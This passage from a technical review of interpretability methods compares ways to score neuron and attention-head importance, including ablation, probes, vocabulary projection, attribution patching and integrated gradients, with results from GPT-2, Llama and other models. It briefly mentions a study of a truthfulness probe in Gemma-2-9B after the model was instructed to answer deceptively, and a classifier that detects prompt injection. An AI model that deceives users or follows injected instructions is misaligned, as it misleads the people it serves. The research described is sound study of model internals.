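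In GPT-2, too, ablation mostly hurt performance on the sense the neurons were selective for. Ablating neurons selective for one sense raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Ablating neurons selective for the other sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with their own sense and lowered it by 0.10 on the rest. The second result is less convincing because ablating random neurons had a larger effect on the sentences where perplexity rose by 0.55, lowering it by 0.64.

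*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found a similarly specific but partial effect in GPT-2. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into many directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. Ablating a feature that responded to a particular name lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on prompts where that name was the answer and had almost no effect on other prompts. With the five most selective features ablated together, the model still answered correctly 98.4% of the time.

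### Ablating the probe or ablating the model

For grammatical properties, researchers use a different kind of score, based on a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the absolute value of their weights in the probe. In most of this work, "neuron" means one coordinate of a layer's output vector, not an MLP neuron.

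One can then zero a neuron either in the probe's input alone or inside the model. Zeroing it in the probe's input leaves the model unchanged, so this test measures how much the probe relies on the neuron. Zeroing it inside the model removes its output from what later layers receive, so only this test gives evidence about what the model uses.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, ablated neurons only in the probe. They kept 20% of the neurons, zeroed the rest and measured the probe's accuracy. The models included BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in missing words, and XLNet, a similar model with a different training objective.

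| Property and model | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, BERT | 96.0% | 90.2% | 28.5% | 16.9% |
| Part of speech, XLNet | 96.1% | 92.3% | 58.2% | 44.6% |
| Syntactic role, BERT | 92.2% | 75.1% | 71.1% | 59.1% |
| Syntactic role, XLNet | 92.6% | 76.5% | 63.7% | 62.4% |

The ranking works well for parts of speech. For a word's syntactic role, the top neurons in BERT are only four points better than random ones, which suggests that many neurons carry the relevant information. The check isn't fully independent of the score, because Durrani and colleagues chose the probe's training settings partly to widen the gap between the top and bottom neurons. They also found that a new probe trained on just 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons identified parts of speech almost as well as one trained on all of them, but this doesn't show that BERT relies on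 those 400.

Dalvi and colleagues ran both kinds of test on recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. They tested their part-of-speech ranking by ablating neurons in the probe's input. Their other ranking orders neurons by similarity across models, and they tested it by ablating neurons in the translation model itself. This ranking also worked in language models, where removing the top neurons raised perplexity much more than removing the bottom ones.

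Removing neurons from the translation model in the order given by the probes did more damage than starting from one end of the cross-model ranking and less than starting from the other. Removing them by the ranking for word meaning did slightly more damage than using the one for parts of speech. These comparisons suggest that the probes found neurons of some use to translation, but without a comparison to randomly chosen neurons, we can't tell whether the probes did better than chance.

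### Removing neurons and shifting them

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested rankings both ways on a multilingual version of BERT. They ranked the 768 neurons in each of layers 2, 7 and 12 for attributes such as tense, number and gender, using three methods:

- Linear ranks neurons by the size of a probe's weights.
- Gaussian adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a probe that assumes normally distributed activations.
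- Probeless, their own method, uses no probe. It ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, masculine and feminine words.

They first showed that a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of a ranking, because it also depends on the probe. They tried each ranking with both the Linear and the Gaussian probe. In about half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, one probe did better with a random or reversed ranking than the other probe did with its own supposedly best ranking. The Gaussian probe, for example, tended to memorise the words' labels, which raised its accuracy whatever ranking it used.

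They then zeroed neurons in the model itself, for English, Spanish and French. In most cases they could remove about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the model's error rate. The three rankings gave similar results, and in some cases removing the lowest-ranked neurons first had more of the desired effect than removing the highest-ranked first. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if". After 600 to 700 removals it mostly predicted punctuation. It rarely produced the same word with a different tense or gender, the error one would expect if the ablation had removed only that attribute.

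All three rankings failed the ablation test. But the model's task was easy, because Antverg and Belinkov did not hide any words from it. It only had to reproduce a word that was already in its input.

Their alternative was to shift the selected neurons towards the values typical of a different attribute. To change a word from masculine to feminine, they replaced each selected activation $h_i$ with

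$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i \left( q_i^{\text{fem}} - q_i^{\text{masc}} \right)$$

where $q_i^{\text{fem}}$ and $q_i^{\text{masc}}$ are the neuron's average activations on feminine and masculine words. The factor $\alpha_i$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. They counted a change as intended if the model produced another form of the same word with a different value of the attribute, as when "sleeps" becomes "slept".

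For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 37% of predictions as intended, with a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing 50 neurons from the same ranking changed 0% as intended, with a 1% error rate. When neurons were shifted, those at the top of every ranking had more effect than random neurons, and those at the bottom had no effect. Probeless usually did worse than the other two methods in the probe tests, but in multilingual BERT it caused the most intended changes in most cases.

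These results show that later layers respond to the top-ranked neurons, a causal effect that zeroing had missed. But a factor of 8 can push activations well outside their usual range, so the results don't show how far the model relies on those neurons in normal use. The comparison also favours Probeless, which ranks neurons by the same difference between two averages that determines the size of each shift. Its top neurons therefore move the most and its bottom neurons barely move.

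Zeroing may also have had little effect because the information was still available elsewhere, as it was when Dalvi and colleagues retrained their probe on low-ranked neurons alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point about removing the single direction that a probe reads, and recommends training a new probe on the ablated activations to check whether the information is gone. In its experiments, erasing everything that a linear probe could find showed that the models did depend on that information. Antverg and Belinkov's zeroing results therefore show that the model can do without particular neurons, not that it ignores tense or gender.

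Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the overlap between features that can be read out and features the model uses. They studied a truthfulness probe in Gemma-2-9B, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

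Ablating features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. Matching the probe is thus weak evidence that the model uses a feature. The probe-only features affected the probe's output more than those near the top of both rankings did, so a test on the probe alone would have favoured the features with less effect on the model's answers.

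### Weight size

The simplest score is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights, which doesn't use activations. Large weights usually pass on large signals, so removing them tends to have a larger effect. Of the scores Zhou and colleagues tried on their scene classifier, only the L1 norm tracked both overall damage and the largest drop for any one class. Barrett and colleagues call it one of the best signals of importance in work on pruning. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distribution of a unit's incoming weights indicates how much damage removing the unit will do.

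But the size of a unit's weights is partly arbitrary. The activation function ReLU replaces negative inputs with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so doubling a ReLU neuron's key $k_i$ doubles its activation $m_i$. Halving its value vector $v_i$ cancels this exactly. The model's output and the damage from removing the neuron stay the same, but a score based on incoming weights doubles.

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, ranked every weight in a network by absolute size and again by how much accuracy fell when they zeroed it. Despite the title, they tested individual weights, which are connections between neurons, rather than whole neurons. The top 10% of the two rankings overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

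That low overlap is weaker evidence against weight size than it looks, because the second ranking is unreliable. Chen and colleagues note that zeroing one weight in a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise. Changing many weights together gave a much clearer result. In ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, adding the same small constant to each of the largest 10% of weights lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points. The same change lowered it by 6 points when applied to a random 10% and by only 1 point when applied to the smallest 10%. Dividing the weights gave an even larger contrast, 79 points against 3, but division changes large weights by more than small ones, so part of that difference comes from the method.

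They also zeroed one tenth of the weights at a time, held those at zero and retrained the rest. The networks recovered from losing any tenth except the one with the largest weights. Within that tenth, the lasting damage in the ResNets came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and removing most of the other large weights did little permanent harm. This test is more lenient than plain ablation because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for the missing ones.

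## Scores based on what a value vector adds to the answer

A large value vector may promote the right answer, a wrong one or no recognisable token. Researchers find out which by comparing the vector with the weights that turn the model's final vector into logits. Several attribution scores build on this comparison, but they differ in whether they also use the neuron's activation and the current contents of the residual stream.

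### Projecting a value vector onto the vocabulary

In its last step, a transformer computes the logit of each token $w$ as the dot product of the final residual stream with $e_w$, the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Vocabulary projection replaces the residual stream with a neuron's value vector $v$. If we ignore later layers and the final rescaling, $e_w \cdot v$ is the amount the neuron adds to the logit of $w$ per unit of activation.

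Suppose the row for "tea" is (1, 0), the row for "car" is (0, 1), and a neuron's value vector is (2, −1). The projection gives 2 for "tea" and −1 for "car". With an activation of 3, the neuron adds 6 to the logit for "tea" and subtracts 3 from the logit for "car".

Researchers usually sort the whole vocabulary by this number and read both ends of the list. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) calls these the top tokens and the last tokens. For one neuron in layer 29 of GPT2-large, Yu and Ananiadou found that the top tokens include "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and "Ireland".

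To turn the projection into a score, let $w$ be the answer token, $m$ the neuron's activation, and $x$ the residual stream just before the neuron's MLP adds its output. Let $p(w \mid u)$ be the probability that $w$ would get if the model used $u$ as its final vector, and $\text{rank}(w)$ the answer's place in the neuron's sorted list. Yu and Ananiadou compared eight scores:

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
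| Vector norm | $\lVert v \rVert$ |
| Activation size | $\lvert m \rvert$ |
| Activation times norm | $\lvert m \rvert \, \lVert v \rVert$ |
| Answer rank | $1/\text{rank}(w)$ |
| Activation times answer rank | $\lvert m \rvert / \text{rank}(w)$ |
| Direct log probability | $\log p(w \mid mv)$ |
| Probability increase | $p(w \mid x + mv) - p(w \mid x)$ |
| Log-probability increase | $\log p(w \mid x + mv) - \log p(w \mid x)$ |

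The first three scores don't depend on the answer. Activation times norm is exactly the length of the change in the MLP's output when one removes the neuron, so *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) uses it to measure a neuron's impact. It doesn't measure the direction of that change.

### The same vector in different contexts

Yu and Ananiadou use the four-token vocabulary described earlier to explain why they prefer the last score. The residual stream gives logits of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits raises that probability to 0.20.

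A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, because adding 3 more to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score based only on the answer's logit would still be twice as high for this neuron, 6 instead of 3. Yu and Ananiadou therefore reject a simplification they find in the work of Geva and colleagues, that a token's probability grows in proportion to $\exp(e_w \cdot v)$.

The effect also depends on the activation's size and sign. Doubling the first neuron's activation makes its contribution 6, 2, 2 and 2, which raises the first token's probability to 0.64. Reversing the sign of the doubled activation makes the contribution −6, −2, −2 and −2, which lowers the probability to less than 0.001, although the activation's size and the vector's norm stay the same.

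Their example keeps the residual stream fixed. Varying it shows why $x$ belongs in the score. Here the same neuron adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 in three contexts, and the first token is always the answer:

| Logits before | Probability before | Probability after | Probability increase | Log-probability increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
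| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Direct log probability is −0.34 in all three rows because it doesn't depend on the context. The other two scores do, but log-probability increase is largest when the answer is still unlikely, while probability increase is largest when the answer already has a substantial probability.

This difference affects which layers score highly in a real model. For each sentence, Yu and Ananiadou moved in 60 equal steps from the vector entering Llama-7B's first layer to the vector leaving its last, and computed the answer's probability at every step. On average, the log probability rose almost in a straight line over the first 40 steps, while most of the rise in probability came in the last 20. Accordingly, the neurons with the highest probability increase were all in the deepest layers, 23 to 31, while those with the highest log-probability increase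 were spread over layers 17 to 31.

Log-probability increases also roughly add up, so one can score a whole layer as well as a single neuron. For questions about capitals in Llama-7B, the scores of all the MLP neurons sum to 5.1, and the scores of whole MLP layers sum to 4.3. The positive neuron scores alone sum to 77.6, so the negative ones must sum to about −72.5, cancelling most of the increase in the answer's log probability.

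### Zeroing the ten top-ranked neurons

In a test published in 2024, Yu and Ananiadou ranked the MLP neurons of GPT2-large and Llama-7B by each of the eight scores. They used TriviaQA questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. They kept only the sentences for which the correct token was among the model's top ten predictions and ranked above every other word in its category, which left 1,350 sentences for GPT2-large and 3,141 for Llama-7B.

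For each sentence and each score, they zeroed the ten highest-ranked neurons and ran the model again. They measured the answer's mean probability, mean log probability and mean reciprocal rank. The reciprocal rank is 1 when the answer is ranked first, ½ when it is second, and so on. Lower values on all three measures mean more damage.

| Neurons zeroed | GPT2-large: reciprocal rank | Probability | Log prob. | Llama-7B: reciprocal rank | Probability | Log prob. |
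|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.361 | 7.1% | −3.15 | 0.551 | 21.5% | −2.24 |
| Log-probability increase | 0.201 | 3.4% | −4.06 | 0.312 | 9.2% | −3.91 |
| Direct log probability | 0.214 | 3.6% | −3.91 | 0.339 | 10.8% | −3.35 |
| Probability increase | 0.219 | 3.7% | −3.92 | 0.345 | 10.0% | −3.57 |
| Activation times answer rank | 0.232 | 4.0% | −3.80 | 0.389 | 13.0% | −3.06 |
| Answer rank | 0.306 | 5.8% | −3.40 | 0.493 | 18.1% | −2.49 |
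| Vector norm | 0.363 | 7.1% | −3.14 | 0.549 | 21.3% | −2.25 |
| Activation times norm | 0.394 | 8.1% | −3.06 | 0.523 | 22.6% | −2.39 |
| Activation size | 0.439 | 8.6% | −3.10 | 0.529 | 22.9% | −2.35 |

Ablating the neurons ranked highest by log-probability increase did the most damage on every measure in both models. In GPT2-large, ablating ten of the 184,320 neurons was enough to halve the answer's probability. But the lead over the next two scores is small, and the table gives no error bars. The difference is clearer between the five scores that use the answer token, which all identified neurons whose ablation did damage, and the three that don't, where ablation did almost none.

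Removing the neurons with the largest activations raised the mean probability of the right answer. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that many of these neurons promote competing tokens. In GPT2-large, all three measures improved. In Llama-7B, the mean probability rose from 21.5% to 22.9%, but the mean log probability and the reciprocal rank both fell. This can happen if the ablation helps on some sentences and badly hurts others. Whether removing these neurons did damage in Llama-7B therefore depends on the measure.

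Removing the neurons with the highest activation times norm did little harm, even though it changes the MLP outputs most. This also addresses the worry that damage from zeroing reflects the size of the disturbance rather than the loss of anything useful. The damage from zeroing the vectors selected by the best score must come from their direction.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, retested seven of the eight scores on the same GPT2-large. For each score, they zeroed the ten top-ranked neurons and measured how well the model predicted the last token in ten hateful Wikipedia comments. Removing the neurons ranked highest by log-probability increase, which they computed by ablating each neuron, again did the most damage by reciprocal rank and log probability. Ranking by vector norm again led to some of the least damage, leaving the token's average probability at 99%. But ranking by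 activation size left it at 0.7%, below the 10% for log-probability increase, while direct log probability and probability increase both left it at 85%. They don't give an average for the intact model, but if removing the largest vectors was as harmless as it was in 2024, the intact model gave these tokens a probability close to 100%. The answers in Yu and Ananiadou's test had much lower probabilities. Ten sentences are too few to overturn a result from 1,350, but they show that activation size may not do as poorly on other kinds of text.

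*NEAT* proposes a score that averages the model's final vectors over many hateful comments and measures how removing a neuron changes the projected log probabilities of hateful words. Removing the ten top-ranked neurons lowered the last token's probability to 0.0005%, below the 0.002% that a uniform guess over GPT-2's vocabulary would give. It seems more likely that the ablation damaged the model generally than that it removed one concept, but Kavuri and colleagues ran this experiment only on hateful text, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

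### Random sets and the bottom of the ranking

The 2024 comparison did not test a random set of ten neurons or a set from the bottom of each ranking. The ranking by vector norm is an unintended control, because it doesn't depend on the input and so picks the same ten neurons for every sentence. Removing them changed almost nothing. But neurons chosen by norm are not a random sample, and they may come from different layers than the neurons that the better scores pick.

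Yu and Ananiadou did use random sets in a larger test of log-probability increase. For each sentence, they zeroed the top 100 MLP neurons together with the top 200 attention neurons, the corresponding units inside attention heads. The answer's probability fell by more than 99% in both models, compared with 0.14% for 300 random neurons. The large drop therefore depends on which neurons are removed, but many other sets of 300 active neurons from the same late layers might cause a drop nearly as large. Testing that would require a layer-matched control.

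The size of the random set also matters, because removing enough random neurons lowers accuracy too. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) used the same score in *ACE*, a method for editing facts, on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B (8 billion). Zeroing the top 1% of neurons for a kind of fact lowered accuracy on that kind by more than 90%. Zeroing a random 1% lowered it by 9.5% in GPT-J and 8.2% in Qwen3-8B.

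Removing the lowest-ranked neurons should make the answer more likely, because their log-probability increases are large negative numbers, which means they push the answer down. The neurons that are dispensable according to this score are in the middle of the ranking, near zero, so pruning would require ranking by absolute value. The 2024 test covers neither group, so its success with the top-ranked neurons provides little evidence about whether the score is safe for pruning.

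It also did not test how well the score orders neurons near the top. *ACE* includes one relevant case, the prompt "Tim Duncan plays the sport of". Yang and colleagues removed 27 high-scoring neurons whose projected vocabulary included the correct token, and the model answered correctly in 3.2% of 1,000 samples. When they instead removed 27 high-scoring neurons without the correct token in their projections, accuracy was 59.4%. This is one prompt, and the two sets may have differed in their exact scores, but the gap suggests combining the score with a look at the projected tokens.

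Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, relied less on direct projection and controlled for layers. They varied how often two symbols appeared in prompts to Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 attention heads, and measured the resulting change in the logit difference between two answer words. They projected each head's output onto that difference only to shortlist 192 heads, then ablated and patched heads to choose final sets of 1 to 12. Zeroing these sets removed 66% to 92% of the effect, compared with 2% to 7% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer.

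This success is only partly due to the projection, because the final choice was based on interventions. Li and colleagues also bound the error in using summed projections to predict an ablation's effect. The bound is the part of the effect that comes from rescaling and from the response of later layers. They have to assume that this part is small, because the fact that the residual stream is a sum doesn't guarantee it.

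### Why direct scores favour late layers

All the scores that use projection estimate a direct effect, as if the neuron's output went straight to the last step. A neuron in the final layer can affect the answer only this way, but an early neuron can also act through later layers. Its value vector need not resemble any token, because those layers can use directions that the unembedding matrix doesn't.

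In a simple example, the residual stream has two coordinates, and only the first affects the answer's logit. An early neuron adds (0, 3). A later neuron has the key (0, 1) and the value vector (2, 0), and its activation function leaves positive inputs unchanged. Its activation is 3, so it adds (6, 0), which raises the logit by 6. The early neuron's direct effect is zero, but removing it reduces the later neuron's activation to zero and lowers the logit by 6.

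Projection from early and middle layers is also less accurate, because the vectors there have a different distribution from those in the last layer. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) call this the main limitation of their score for attention heads and suggest learning a separate projection for each layer. They studied a 12-layer classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning hidden instructions designed to hijack a language model. They ablated six heads chosen by direct projection, by each head's share of the residual stream, or by the product of the two. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.007 to 0.015. The product did best for heads that matter to attacks, and projection alone for heads that matter to harmless prompts. The study had no random set of heads for comparison, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods beat chance.

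Late layers do sometimes write the answer. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, used direct projection to trace errors in which a model writes the wrong sign, plus or minus, in an otherwise correct calculation. In all five models they studied this way, a few late MLP layers or a band of them contributed most to the written sign. Subtracting a single "sign direction" from the residual stream flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in one calculus task in Llama-3.3-70B, but it flipped almost none in Phi-4, whose sign-writing layers are just as late.

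Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. In Phi-4, about 15 layers write the sign, and the median lead over the other sign is 17.8 logits. Their intervention changes a direction instead of removing neurons, but the same reasoning applies to ablation. A layer's share of the credit doesn't show whether removing the layer would change the answer, because that also depends on the size of the lead.

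### Query neurons

Yu and Ananiadou call neurons with a large direct effect *value neurons*, and neurons that act by activating them *query neurons*. To find the second kind, they use the formula for a neuron's activation, $m_j = f(x \cdot k_j)$. The stream $x$ is a sum of earlier contributions, so the input to $f$ splits into one term for each earlier neuron:

$$x \cdot k_j = \sum_i m_i \, (v_i \cdot k_j) + \text{other terms}$$

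The query score of neuron $i$ for value neuron $j$ is neuron $i$'s term in this sum. In the two-coordinate example, the early neuron's term is (0, 3) · (0, 1) = 3, which is the later neuron's entire activation. The score does not account for the nonlinearity of $f$ or for any layers in between that might pass the signal on.

Yu and Ananiadou applied the method in two stages. The late MLP value neurons got most of their activation from middle and late attention layers, and the important attention neurons got most of theirs from early and middle MLP layers. Yu and Ananiadou then ranked early MLP neurons by a weighted sum of their query scores over the top 200 attention neurons, and zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked for each sentence. This lowered the answer's probability by 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% when they zeroed 1,000 random neurons.

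Vocabulary projection would have missed most of these query neurons, since Yu and Ananiadou found few with recognisable top tokens. The top tokens of one in GPT2-large's first layer include "Lion", "Bull", "Liver" and "riot". Query neurons also vary more from sentence to sentence than value neurons. In Llama-7B, an average of 14.1% of the top 300 value neurons recurred in more than half of the sentences about the same kind of fact, compared with 5.2% of the top 300 query neurons.

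The comparison with random neurons is less convincing here than it was for value neurons. In GPT2-large, the first MLP layer ranked highest as a source of activation for all six kinds of answer. Every later layer depends on it, so removing many of its active neurons might damage any prediction, whatever their query scores. A comparison with random neurons from the same layers would help to show whether the query scores predict damage, and a test on unrelated text would help to show whether the damage is specific to the answers studied.

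*ACE* checked the proposed mechanism more directly, on questions that need two facts, such as the country where a certain athlete's sport began. In GPT-J, Yang and colleagues removed the top 100 query neurons from each of MLP layers 16 and 18, and performance fell by 46% and 62%. The number of active value neurons fell from 28 to 6 in layer 17, from 16 to 4 in layer 18 and from 33 to 7 in layer 19, while only 12 switched off elsewhere. This pattern fits the idea that query neurons activate particular later neurons better than the idea that the ablation merely disrupted the whole model. *ACE* then edits both query and value layers. *Back Attention* (2025), which also studies multi-step reasoning, uses log-probability increase only for the deep layers.

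Other work supports reading connections from the weights. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) ranks earlier units by the dot product of their output vectors with a neuron's input weights, combined with how much their activations vary. In three sizes of GPT-2, the dot product alone selected the units a neuron depends on almost as well as the full score did. In a fourth size and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the full score did noticeably better. Activation variance alone did much worse in every model.

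Scores for a component's influence on later components can also predict damage. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) adds up how strongly each component drives all later MLPs and, separately, all later attention heads. It compares these totals with the rise in perplexity when the component is knocked out, using 200 sentences and five models. Within a layer, the average rank correlation was 0.86 to 0.96 for influence on MLPs and 0.72 to 0.86 for influence on attention. These correlations are much higher than those for selectivity, and they don't come merely from identifying the right layer, since they hold within layers.

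Scores that include indirect effects can count the same effect twice. In the two-coordinate example, removing either neuron takes 6 away from the answer, so these scores add up to 12, twice the true total. Direct scores add up correctly but assign the early neuron zero. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found no unbiased choice between the two. It scored neurons in Pythia-1B with gradients, once blocking the routes through later MLPs and once leaving them open. The rankings differed, but both supported the paper's main conclusion that the top 16 neurons added little to what attention heads could explain early in training, and much more late in training.

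## Gradient scores as estimates of damage

A gradient includes the effects a neuron has through later layers, which its direct effect leaves out. The gradient is the rate at which the output would change if the neuron's activation moved slightly and every later layer responded. Multiplying that rate by the change an ablation makes to the activation gives an estimate of the damage. The estimate assumes that the rate stays constant between the normal activation and its replacement, and most of its errors come from that assumption.

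Let $M(a)$ be the model's performance on one input as a function of one unit's activation $a$, with all later layers recomputed. Replacing $a$ with $a'$ changes performance by $\Delta = M(a') - M(a)$. Near $a$, the curve almost coincides with its tangent line, so

$$\Delta \approx \hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\, M'(a)$$

In activation patching, $a'$ is the unit's activation on a contrasting input. In zero ablation, $a'$ is 0, so the estimated change is $-a\,M'(a)$ and the estimated damage is gradient times activation. If the unit's activation is a vector, such as an attention head's output, the product is a dot product.

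In the two-coordinate example of the previous section, the early neuron had a direct effect of 0, but removing it lowered the logit by 6. The neuron contributes (0, 3), and the gradient of the logit with respect to that contribution is (1, 2). Their dot product is 6, which equals the true damage.

Nanda introduced this estimate in *Attribution Patching* as a fast substitute for activation patching. It scores all units with one run on each of the two inputs and one backward pass, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each unit. Nanda estimates that it is about 30,000 times faster for scoring every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. Neurons are far more numerous than attention heads. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that a 1,024-token prompt produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla.

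### Flat and curved responses

A one-unit model shows how a tangent-line estimate can miss damage. Suppose performance is $m = \min(h, 1)$ and the unit's activation is $h = 2$. The function is flat at $h = 2$, so the gradient and the score are both 0. Yet zeroing the unit lowers $m$ from 1 to 0. The higher derivatives at $h = 2$ are also 0, so adding higher-order terms to the expansion doesn't improve the estimate.

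In the second model, $m = h^2$ and $h = 1$. The gradient is 2, so the estimated change from zeroing $h$ is −2, but the true change is −1. Here the second derivative, which is 2, does help. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion is ½ × 2 × (−1)² = 1, and adding it to the estimate gives the correct change, −2 + 1 = −1.

Both failures disappear if one averages the gradient over the whole path from the old activation to the new one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, called this method integrated gradients:

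$$\text{IG} = (a' - a) \int_0^1 M'\big(a + t(a' - a)\big)\, dt$$

As $h$ falls from 2 to 0, the gradient of $\min(h, 1)$ is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half. Its average is ½, and −2 × ½ = −1, so the method recovers the full damage of 1. For $h^2$, starting from $h = 1$, the gradient falls evenly from 2 to 0. Its average is 1, and −1 × 1 is again −1. Sundararajan and colleagues used the first function, written in another form, to argue that plain gradients can assign zero credit to an input that changes the prediction.

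For a single unit, integrated gradients is exact because integrating a rate of change gives the total change. But with ten points on the path, it needs ten backward passes per unit, while patching the unit directly gives the same number in one forward pass. For single units, it is therefore mainly useful as a reference when testing approximations that need less compute.

The method takes little compute if all units move towards their replacements together, since each point on the path can then be used for every unit. But the scores may then differ from the damage caused by removing each unit alone. For example, if the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, and both shrink to zero in proportion, $x_1$ is always the smaller, so it gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Yet zeroing $x_2$ alone would lower the output from 1 to 0. The scores have a property that Sundararajan and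 colleagues call completeness, which means they add up to the damage from removing everything. That damage is 1 here, so the scores can't also match the two single-unit damages, which add up to 2.

Some performance measures give every unit a gradient score of 0. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point to KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the intact model's. It is 0 when nothing is ablated and can never be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is 0. A second-order term can still register the damage because the function is curved at its minimum.

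### Freezing parts of the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, costs the same as attribution patching and uses no extra points on the path. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference between the two activations but multiply it by a different coefficient in place of the gradient. The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Bach and colleagues developed for scoring pixels. In a transformer, it amounts to running the backward pass while treating some quantities as constants:

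| Operation | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|
| Normalisation | The scale by which the layer divides its input |
| Attention | The attention weights |
| GELU or SiLU activation | The factor that multiplies the input |
| Product of two activations (a gate) | Half of the product |

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\Phi(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = 1$, the factor and the output are both 0.84, so zeroing $x$ lowers the output by 0.84. The ordinary gradient overestimates this drop at 1.08, because it includes the change in the factor as $x$ changes. RelP freezes the factor at 0.84 and gives the exact drop here, because the product is zero at $x = 0$ whatever the factor is.

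The gradient is sometimes the better choice. If a patch raises $x$ from 1 to 2 instead, the output rises by 1.11, which is close to the gradient's estimate of 1.08. RelP's estimate of 0.84 is too low.

The rule for gates, which halves the gradient, has a similar limit. It works for $h^2$, which can be treated as a gate that multiplies $h$ by itself. At $h = 1$ the gradient is 2, so halving it gives a coefficient of 1 and an estimated change of −1 when $h$ is zeroed, which is correct. But if two different units $u$ and $v$ supply the factors, zeroing $u$ removes the whole product $uv$. The gradient score then estimates the damage exactly, while the halved score gives $uv/2$.

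Sundararajan and colleagues object to relevance propagation in general because two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. The objection also applies to predicting damage, because if two networks respond identically to every value of a unit, ablating it does the same damage in both, and if the scores differ, at least one is wrong. Freezing can still be a good approximation in practice. On the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains on attention outputs were smaller, and users have to choose suitable rules for each type of model.

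### Important units with low scores

Researchers often use gradient scores as a first screen, then patch the top-ranked units to measure their true effects. Patching reveals which of these scores were too high, but it misses important units that scored too low to be selected. Nanda, like Kramár et al., therefore treats false negatives as the more serious error, as they are in pruning.

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, and found two kinds of false negative. One occurs when attention is saturated. An attention head compares a query vector at one position with key vectors at earlier positions, and a softmax turns the match scores into weights. If only one key changes, its weight is an S-shaped function of its match score, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a patch lowers the score, measured relative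 to the other keys, from 8 to −2. The weight falls from nearly 1 to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 8, so the gradient estimate is only −0.003.

To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute for all queries and keys together than two ordinary runs of the model. Recomputing the attention weights accounted for most of the improvement for attention units in the largest Pythia model on a prompt about cities and countries.

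The other kind of error occurs when a neuron's direct and indirect effects partly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the answer's score by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate of that effect is −5 and the neuron's score is 0, even though its true effect is 1.

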